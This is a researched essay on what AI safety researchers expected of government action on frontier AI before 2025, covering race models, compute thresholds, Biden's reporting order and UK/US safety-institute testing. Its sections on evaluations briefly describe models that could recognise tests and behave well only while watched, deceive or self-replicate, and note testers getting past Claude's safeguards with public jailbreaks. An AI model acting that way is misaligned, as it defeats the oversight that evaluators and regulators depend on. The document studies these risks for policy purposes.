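# What AI safety researchers expected governments to do about frontier AI before 2025

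## Who were these researchers, and why did they turn to governments in 2023?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and people in the field call these companies frontier developers, or labs. In 2023 and 2024, many researchers who feared that such models could cause a catastrophe expected governments to restrain the labs. They expected governments to require reports on training, test models before release, perhaps require a licence from a regulator to train or release a model, and later set international limits.

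*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) put the scale of a catastrophe at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It could result from misuse, such as terrorists getting a model's help with a weapon, or from misalignment, when a model pursues goals that nobody intended.

Alignment researchers work on preventing that second failure by trying to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Some worked at the labs and others at nonprofits such as the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. AI governance researchers study the laws, institutions and company rules that might keep AI in check, and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford employed many of them. The academics were the best known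 to the public. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley had co-written the standard AI textbook.

These groups overlapped a good deal. Shevlane and his 20 co-authors came from twelve organisations, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities. So some of the people proposing outside checks on the labs worked for those labs, which gave them unusual knowledge of the models and a stake in the rules.

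### The race argument

The reasoning behind their turn to governments is older than ChatGPT. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled it as a game in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

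If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. With enmity *e* between teams, winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. With *n* teams, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*), or at complete safety once µ reaches *e* × *n*. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, safety settles at one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team case removes the risk. No team wants a disaster, and all would do better if all were more careful, but none gains by being careful alone.

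Armstrong and colleagues also found that the game is safest when nobody knows anything about anyone's capability, which suggests that openness doesn't always help. But a confidential report to a regulator would presumably not tip off rivals the way a public one might.

The game has a single finish line and a single winner, which is a strong assumption. Writing from OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) assumed less in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They assumed only that several companies are trying to stay ahead of each other and that whoever ships first gains a moderate advantage. In most industries, they argued, customers, liability law and regulation push companies towards safe products. Each of these pressures is weaker for AI, because customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is and part of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Safety then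 becomes a collective action problem, in which each company might prefer that all take care but loses by being the first to do so. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the advantage of shipping first may not exist, since late entrants often do better, and they presented their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios.

Their remedies were mostly for the companies themselves, such as joint safety research and more openness to oversight. By 2023 these looked inadequate. That February, as Microsoft launched an AI-powered search engine, its chief executive Satya Nadella announced that "a race starts today". Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors quote him in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), where they argue that companies with rigorous safety procedures will be slower and risk losing to those without. OpenAI had expressed the same worry in its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier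 Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which warned of a late-stage "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A lab that stops to fix a problem can't make its competitors stop too, but a law can bind every lab in the country at once, so that the first to act isn't put at a disadvantage.

The argument that a race between developers calls for state action has gaps. A national law applies only within that country's borders, and countries race each other too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that safety cooperation needs commitment over years or decades, while elections bring in leaders who may drop what their predecessors negotiated. Enforcement could also conceivably come from outside the state. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists on risks that still included competitive dynamics, one anonymous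 expert proposed that developers form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it. Few people in 2023 were counting on developers to enforce safety in a way like this.

### Two public statements and the government response

The first big public appeal went to the labs. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and reported in the press a week later, called on them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, and liability for harm caused by AI. Bengio signed, as his institute, Mila, reported in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), and the letter has since gathered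 31,810 signatures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, stressed in a set of FAQs that it did not want a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

No lab paused, and by September the organiser of an online *Debate series* on the subject thought the letter was unlikely to stop development, but that it had drawn substantial attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk.

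On 30 May the heads of several labs backed a far shorter text. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives its single sentence, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not. The sentence proposes no policy, which is probably why so many people could sign it. Its organisers mainly wanted to make the worry respectable. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks.

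Governments then moved faster than they usually do on a new technology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | The press reports the pause letter |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven US companies give the White House voluntary safety commitments |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which obliges developers of the largest models to report to the government |
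| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England; Britain and the US announce AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced models |
| 21–22 May 2024 | At a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| 29 August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to give the US institute access to new models before release |
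| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for the largest models |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump, whose party has promised to repeal the executive order, wins the US presidential election |

### Compute thresholds and dangerous-capability evaluations

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful models need a way to identify them. Both the executive order and the AI Act use a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies, counted in arithmetic operations over a whole training run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. The American threshold was 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, reaching it would take some 53,000 of these chips running nonstop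 for ten weeks, which only a very rich company could afford. The European threshold is 10²⁵, a tenth as high.

Thresholds count operations rather than measure danger mostly because operations are easy to count. A company can estimate the figure before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing any secrets, and small firms fall below the threshold automatically. More computation also tends, on average, to produce a more capable model. But Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect proxy for risk. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation, and improvements made after the main training run can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. Meanwhile, as training runs grow, more models cross a fixed threshold. Training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so the gap between the European and American thresholds amounted to roughly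 twenty months of growth. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts much of the criticism but still defends the threshold as a simple, if imperfect, way to spot potentially dangerous systems in advance.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm. Testers might check whether it can find and exploit security holes in software, guide someone through making a biological weapon, deceive people, or copy itself to other computers. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. A separate alignment evaluation then tests whether the model is inclined to use those abilities harmfully. Sufficiently worrying results should delay a training run or stop one already under way.

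Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that such tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, since a slightly different setting or some extra training may bring the ability out. Shevlane and colleagues also list the ability to notice an evaluation among those to test for. A model with that ability could behave well only while it is being tested.

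Because both tools have weaknesses, Heim and Koessler proposed using them in sequence. The threshold determines which models the regulator examines, and the evaluations then help determine which safeguards the developer must put in place.

### Three positions

Some researchers wanted an immediate slowdown. Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, argued for one in *We're not ready* (October 2023). He saw more than a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, while adequate security and alignment could take far longer, perhaps decades. He also argued that nobody could rule out catastrophe from a model only modestly larger than the current ones, and that if thieves copied and spread such a model, later improvements might make it more dangerous. Yudkowsky explained in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*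 (2023) that he refused to sign the March letter because he thought it asked for too little.

Others asked for rules that take effect when dangerous capabilities appear. Such rules appeal because people who disagree about the future can agree on them. In the final version of their paper, published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for policies that "automatically trigger" at capability milestones, with strict requirements that take effect if AI advances quickly and relax if it does not. Labs could start on their own with if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. A lab's published set of these became known as a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic issued one in September 2023. Christiano thought very good policies of this kind might cut the risk tenfold, but he wrote in *Thoughts on responsible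 scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary action was not enough and that regulation, then international coordination, would have to follow. The testing nonprofit METR, which had helped develop the idea, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that it also expected voluntary commitments to fall short.

A third group expected little good from government action. Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (September 2023) that a pause should be judged by what real governments would impose, which she expected to be national and to leave chip-making alone. Research would move to laxer countries, and alignment researchers would lose access to stronger models they could learn from. Chips would keep improving, by her estimate sixteenfold in ten years, so ending the pause would cause a sudden jump in capability. She thought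 a worldwide pause was unlikely and would be even worse, because enforcing it might require a global tyranny. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* objected to ordinary regulation as well, predicting that companies would pass off each new model as a slightly improved old one to avoid re-certification, and compared this to Boeing's 737 MAX.

Belrose's claim about a sudden jump was open to question. A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical example of one. Her broader worry, that governments would handle a pause badly, was harder to dismiss, and people in the other camps shared it. Christiano thought that a pause in the West alone, with chip production untouched, would have ambiguous effects. Karnofsky, who would have stopped everything if it were up to him, guessed that an American moratorium passed by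 law would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first. He guessed that a pause would probably be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next party in power was likely to overturn.

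## What was compulsory reporting to the US government meant to achieve?

A government has to know what AI companies are building before it can restrain them. In 2023 the US government relied mostly on what the companies chose to disclose. President Biden tried to change that with section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023. Any company training a sufficiently large model would have to tell the Department of Commerce about the training, how it protected the finished model, and the results of its safety tests. Many researchers hoped these reports would inform officials and later give them grounds to intervene.

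### The legal basis and the contents of the reports

Congress had not voted on any significant AI bill that year, so Biden needed an existing law. He chose the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry in support of national defence. Commerce explained in a later proposal in the Federal Register (2024) that the Act lets the president demand reports from companies, inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony. He can use these powers to study whether American industry can support the national defence, a term that includes homeland security, energy production and space.

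The order (Federal Register, 2023) applies the reporting duty to "dual-use foundation models". These models learn from broad data, work in many contexts and have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. They also perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last is close to what alignment researchers feared. The definition covers what a model can do without safeguards for users, so companies could not avoid the duty by adding them.

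The companies had to keep the government informed about any training under way or planned, including the measures that protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how the weights were protected. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer, and so without most of the developer's safeguards.

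Finally, companies had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards, had 270 days to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

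A company that had run no such tests would have had no results to send in the meantime. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, worried in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023) that a duty to disclose results might discourage companies from testing. But he also expected it to encourage testing, since a company with nothing to report would stand out.

Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models that might be useful for cyberattacks.

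### The size of the threshold

Biden meant the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to be provisional, and left the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because such models can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

Suppose that one H100, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the A100, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. This is lower than its rated speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so one chip would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 29,000 chips running continuously for 100 days.

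By comparison, Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, reported an estimate by the research organisation Epoch that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about a fifth of the threshold amount. The same arithmetic, applied to that estimate and to the biological threshold, gives these figures:

| Training run | Operations | H100 chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological models | 10²³ | 29 |
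| GPT-4, on Epoch's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5,800 |
| General threshold | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |

A well-funded university laboratory could manage the first of these.

The reporting threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would complete 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days. The 29,000 chips in the example would fall well short of the threshold even at their rated maximum, so a company could train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. The cluster reports would therefore have been an incomplete check on a developer that did not report a training run.

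No model had yet used 10²⁶ operations, according to Henshall. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall about a briefing he had attended, where an administration official said the White House had chosen that threshold so that it would miss existing models but probably catch the next generation. Scientific American likewise expected the rule to apply to the next version of GPT. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that systems from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already met the threshold, but this was probably a mistake. Almost a year later, the Commerce Department still put the threshold above "all or virtually all models in use".

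Some people worried about AI risk thought the reporting threshold was too high. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *On the Executive Order* argued that a report is a small burden on a company and gives the government a chance to track the risk, and that many people saw a real possibility of a catastrophically dangerous model at 10²⁶ operations within three to five years. Mowshowitz thought a lower threshold would have provoked more resistance, and he accepted some risk that this one was too high. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists was concerned that companies might design models to stay just below the threshold, particularly if reporting put their trade secrets at risk.

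### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, just inside the order's 90-day deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory one-time survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed to make reporting permanent.

Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or to acquire a cluster above the threshold. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions about training, weights, red-teaming and other safety matters, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete any incomplete answers and seven days to clarify any unclear ones. Once a company had reported anything,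 it would have to confirm every quarter in which it had nothing new to report, until it had done so seven times in a row.

The reports would have given officials notice of a large training run before it began, which testing the finished model could not do. The bureau promised to keep companies' answers confidential. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. According to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a company that failed to comply risked civil and criminal penalties. The rule covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States, so a Chinese company training a model in China would not have had to report it.

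The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, so Commerce had to justify it as a matter of national defence, and its reasons differed from those of safety researchers. It wanted to know whether American companies were building enough frontier models for military equipment, intelligence and cybersecurity, and whether the government should stimulate their development. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use and secure against attack. The reason closest to the researchers' concerns was that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use a model to develop weapons. Commerce wrote that it needed to know what dangerous capabilities companies had found, including any sign that a model could replicate itself, so that the government could decide whether to counteract those capabilities or ensure that safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.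 The proposal included no procedure for halting a training run or blocking a release.

### What researchers expected to follow

Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, saw the reports mainly as a way to inform the government. She told Henshall that a few companies were in effect telling the government that they did not know what their systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous, which she called "kind of crazy". The government responded that it needed to be better informed.

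Others saw reporting mostly as a first step. Mowshowitz wrote that under the new rule, a company that trained a model above the threshold had to report it but could do what it wanted. He valued the order as a foundation for later measures, which he said might include safety requirements for training and releasing large models and restrictions on foreign access to computing power. He especially welcomed the threshold because it laid the groundwork for regulating computing power. He knew of no other proposal that could plausibly hold back artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) until it was safe to build.

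A commenter on a round-up of reactions to the order thought its vocabulary mattered more than its duties. Passing a fire-safety standard for restaurants is fairly easy when the law already has a concept of a restaurant and officials already keep track of them. The order put "model weights", computing thresholds and training clusters into government documents, so that later AI laws could build on these terms in a similar way.

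The Center for AI Safety was more reserved. In *AI Safety Newsletter #25*, it noted that the order let the White House see how companies developed models and managed risks, but did not require them to adopt adequate safety practices. It argued that binding requirements were still necessary to stop companies from releasing unsafe systems.

Opponents of regulation expected much the same sequence and disliked the order for that reason. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in a headline that it threatened to put AI in a "regulatory cage". Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, worried about how officials might later carry it out. Mowshowitz, who collected these responses, conceded that modest rules often grow into burdensome ones, but thought the lesson was a poor fit for AI because the possible harm was so great. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash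 Kapoor, computer scientists who favour openly available models, were less worried. They observed that the threshold was well above any existing open model and that the order contained neither the licensing nor the liability rules they feared.

Both hopes and fears therefore turned on what officials would do once they had the reports, and on this the order was almost silent.

### What would happen if a model failed its tests?

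The day after the order was signed, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said on television that the reports would "allow us to judge" whether the companies' safety precautions were enough, and that the government planned to hold the companies accountable. But the order didn't specify what would happen if a company reported a dangerous model, which Toner called "totally unclear".

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, believed that the government would block the model's release or even order the company to delete it. He reasoned that presidents had recently used the Defense Production Act to force companies to make things against their will, and that its powers were broad enough to stop production too.

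Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Army and Air Force, doubted this. He considered it "very aggressive" to use the Act even to compel disclosure. He thought companies could challenge that in court but probably wouldn't, because almost all of those affected were already working with the government voluntarily. If officials tried to use the Act against the developer of an unsafe model, though, he thought they would be stretching it and might well be sued.

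Commerce's proposal, ten months later, fits Blanchard's reading better because it relied on the Act's power to collect information and claimed no power over what companies did with their models. Hammond may still have been right about an emergency, when a president might act first and argue about the law afterwards. But people who were counting on reporting to restrain the labs could not assume that this would happen.

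Toner concluded that the order put "the ball in Congress's court". Congress could turn what she considered a tentative first version into something firmer and address problems that the executive branch could not. Scharre was more enthusiastic, calling the order a "significant step forward" for AI safety in a statement his think tank, CNAS (2023), issued on the day of the signing.

An executive order is also easy to undo, since any later president can cancel it with another. The experts in Henshall's article worried more about whether agencies would carry out Biden's order. Kaushik recalled that Donald Trump's 2019 AI order had lacked support from senior officials, and that only one department had put it into practice. He thought Biden's had a better chance because the top of the White House backed it. Holden Karnofsky's worry about pauses that rest on executive orders applied to the reporting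 rule too, since that backing would help only while the same people were in the White House.

### Revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Commerce had proposed a rule to carry out Biden's order, but the public comment period closed only on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the election. Hinckley Allen had expected a final version within months.

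Probably no model in public use had crossed 10²⁶ operations by January 2025. But Commerce's remark about "all or virtually all" models dates from September 2024, and companies may have crossed the threshold in training runs over the next four months without announcing it. The first reportable models were due at about the time the duty to report them ended. Epoch estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was doubling every six months, and at that pace a fivefold increase over GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would take about fourteen months.

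The government therefore lost little information about models already on the market. It mainly lost the quarterly notices, which would have warned it of large training runs up to six months in advance. It also lost the right to demand red-team results that companies preferred to keep private, details of how well they protected their model weights, and regular updates on where the largest clusters were. It still had the answers to the January 2024 survey, though these would soon be out of date.

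The August 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute bound only the two companies that had signed them. Several states later took up compulsory reporting. Trump signed an order on frontier AI in June 2026, but Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* describes its testing regime as voluntary. The Defense Production Act remained in force throughout, so a president who wanted the reports back could probably have ordered another survey without waiting for Congress.

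## What was government testing before release meant to catch?

Under Biden's reporting rule, officials would have learned only what a company's own testers had found. A company in a hurry to launch may not look very hard for problems, or may play down the ones it finds. So many researchers also wanted governments to test frontier models themselves before release. They hoped government testers would discover dangerous abilities while there was still time to fix a model or hold it back. They were worried about much the same dangers as those in the executive order, from weapons and cyberattacks to loss of control.

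Britain moved first, in May 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to let British officials test their companies' new models before release. Sunak announced this in June as "early or priority access". His staff had negotiated that wording with the labs, but nobody had yet worked out what it meant in practice.

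### What countries and companies agreed at Bletchley

The summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023 produced two documents that later commentary often treated as one. The better known is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and listed "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the sources of risk. Governments had rarely addressed alignment researchers' concern so directly. On testing, however, the countries did little more than encourage developers to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous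 capabilities.

The second document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), dealt only with testing, and China did not take part. Ten countries and the EU backed it, together with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The governments recognised their "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluated frontier models before and after deployment. They planned to build up their own testing staff, work towards shared standards, and pass results to other countries where a company would deploy the model, if they could do so safely.

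The statement limited each government's role to models developed within its own borders, under whatever law applied there, and most of the ten companies were American. Developers remained responsible for devising and running safety tests. The statement set no minimum time for testing, did not require any company to hand over a model, and did not specify what would happen if a model did badly.

Sunak described the result in stronger terms, calling it a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He complained that until then only the companies had tested their own products. In its summary of the summit, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models. The statement itself did not bind the labs to give access before every major launch,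 though anyone who followed the summit through these descriptions could reasonably have believed they had promised it.

Sunak also turned his task force into a permanent body, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). The US government announced a counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The British institute's first goal was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. It had £100 million of public money, which TIME estimated was around ten times the American institute's budget.

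### How a test worked

To test the models, British officials asked the labs for the weights, which would have let them study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The labs refused because giving their most valuable property to one government would make it harder to refuse others, and because they had spent millions protecting it from theft. The officials dropped the request and, TIME reported, privately conceded that they should never have made it. They also concluded that keeping the labs friendly mattered more than pressing them, since the institute could not test models without the labs' consent.

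The testers connected to models running on the companies' own computers. Some researchers worried that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. Under the eventual compromise, the labs kept no logs of the tests and did not ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers entered no classified information and used harmless stand-ins instead. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, explained that a model able to give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

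US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how they tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on practice tasks and checked the results for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was. They then corrected the prompts and the software around the model, ran the full set of tests, and wrote up their findings. Without such corrections, a model that fails only because of a badly worded prompt will look safer than it is.

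Many of the tests ran the model as an agent that took a series of actions instead of answering one question. The testers' software gave it a task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and returned the output. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

For tasks where an attacker could easily check whether an attempt had worked, the institutes counted a success if the model solved the task at least once in several tries. With ten tries, they called this measure Pass@10. It is more relevant than the single-try success rate to an attacker who can keep trying, and it can be much higher. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

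The institutes gave the company their first findings before release, while the public learned less, and later. The UK institute withheld all its biology results for Claude. TIME found that the institute, citing security and intellectual property, often disclosed neither its results nor whether companies had acted on them. The institutes warned readers not to take their results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. Irving explained, as Bengio and colleagues had, that the science was not strong enough to rule out every risk.

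In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the UK institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks. The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models* noted that no policy prevented a company from releasing a model that testers had found risky. The company could fix the model, delay it or release it unchanged. The UK institute could not legally compel a lab to do anything, and the American one relied on voluntary agreements.

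### Access in 2024

By February 2024 the UK institute had access to Gemini Ultra, an unreleased Google model. Two people with knowledge of its test of the model told TIME that the institute found no previously unknown significant risks.

The other leading labs were slower. In the spring Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute access to their models before release, and the AI Safety Newsletter cited this as a sign that the Bletchley commitments had fallen through. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the British institute time to test it first. The newsletter described Claude 3 as the most powerful language model then available to the public. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, objected to going through a different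 procedure in every country and told Politico that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

If Sunak's speech described these companies' promise correctly, they broke it. The written statement gives them only a weak defence, because they were evidently content to let his version stand in public.

Access improved over the rest of the year. The two institutes signed an agreement, dated 2 April by AISI, to test models together and share what they learned. In June the UK institute tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sent its results to the US institute. A forum post on that launch, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred from Anthropic's silence that the access had been as shallow as possible. It argued that testers with such limited access could easily miss abilities that users would later bring out, since users have far more time and can apply techniques invented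 after the launch.

On 29 August OpenAI and Anthropic signed their access agreements with the US institute. In October Biden issued a national security memorandum directing the institute to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, on classified evaluations. By January 2025, TIME reported, the UK institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch, so much of its work may have concerned models that people were already using.

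### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes published detailed results for two models in 2024. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the findings followed on 18 December.

For the first of these tests, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compared the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

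| Institute and task | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| US: improving other AI models (100% = the best human improvement) | 57% | 48% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

In biology, the US institute gave the model multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It did about as well as the other models and mostly far worse than human experts, but it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use bioinformatics software. The institutes also attacked the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. In most cases, publicly known jailbreaks defeated the version of the safeguards that the US institute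 tested, and the British testers could routinely get past the version they tested.

The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for regulation, called these results alarming in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. Its case was stronger on the safeguards than on biology, since answering questions about sequences is still a long way from making a weapon. On the safeguards, the institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness and that a developer may have further defences against misuse. Still, the test had found the kind of weakness it was meant to find, and Anthropic released the model after receiving the findings.

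US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 on biology, cyberattacks and software development, but did not test its safeguards. The US institute used the same 40 hacking challenges, called Cybench, in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Within ten tries, o1 solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. It solved 35% on an average single try, so the extra tries added only 10 percentage points, which suggests that it could solve some challenges fairly reliably and many not at all. On the British institute's easier tasks, set at the level of a technically minded non-expert, o1 scored 79% and the best comparison model 90%. At apprentice level, both scored 46%. Experts from the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency also read records of the models' attempts.

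These numbers are imprecise. With 40 challenges, the 45% and 35% correspond to 18 and 14 solved, and each has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Changes in method can move the scores just as much. The four models that the institutes compared with o1 had all been included in the Claude test, where the highest score on the apprentice-level tasks was 36%. A few weeks later, one of them scored 46%, presumably because the testers had improved their software or allowed more attempts. An official who relied on the earlier figure would have underestimated what a model already on the market could do.

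The version of o1 that they tested also differed slightly from the one released to the public. It lacked some planned safeguards, and it had trouble calling software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers had to build workarounds. They acknowledged that a version better adapted to tools might do better on many of the tests.

In both reports, the institutes described their testing time only as a "limited period of access". Later cases give some idea of how long testers had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists dates that companies and testers disclosed. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before its launch. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. It had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and four weeks between receiving its first version of GPT-5 and the model's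 release. The institutes wrote that longer tests with more resources would support firmer conclusions.

### Could testing reduce risk without a power to block?

The institutes could run the kind of evaluations that Shevlane and colleagues had proposed, but they had no power to stop a training run over the results. They also tested late. A week before launch, the company has already paid for the training run and announced the product to its staff, and the weights can already be stolen. A test at that point cannot prevent harm during training or while the company uses the model internally, when some alignment researchers expected a misaligned model to first cause trouble.

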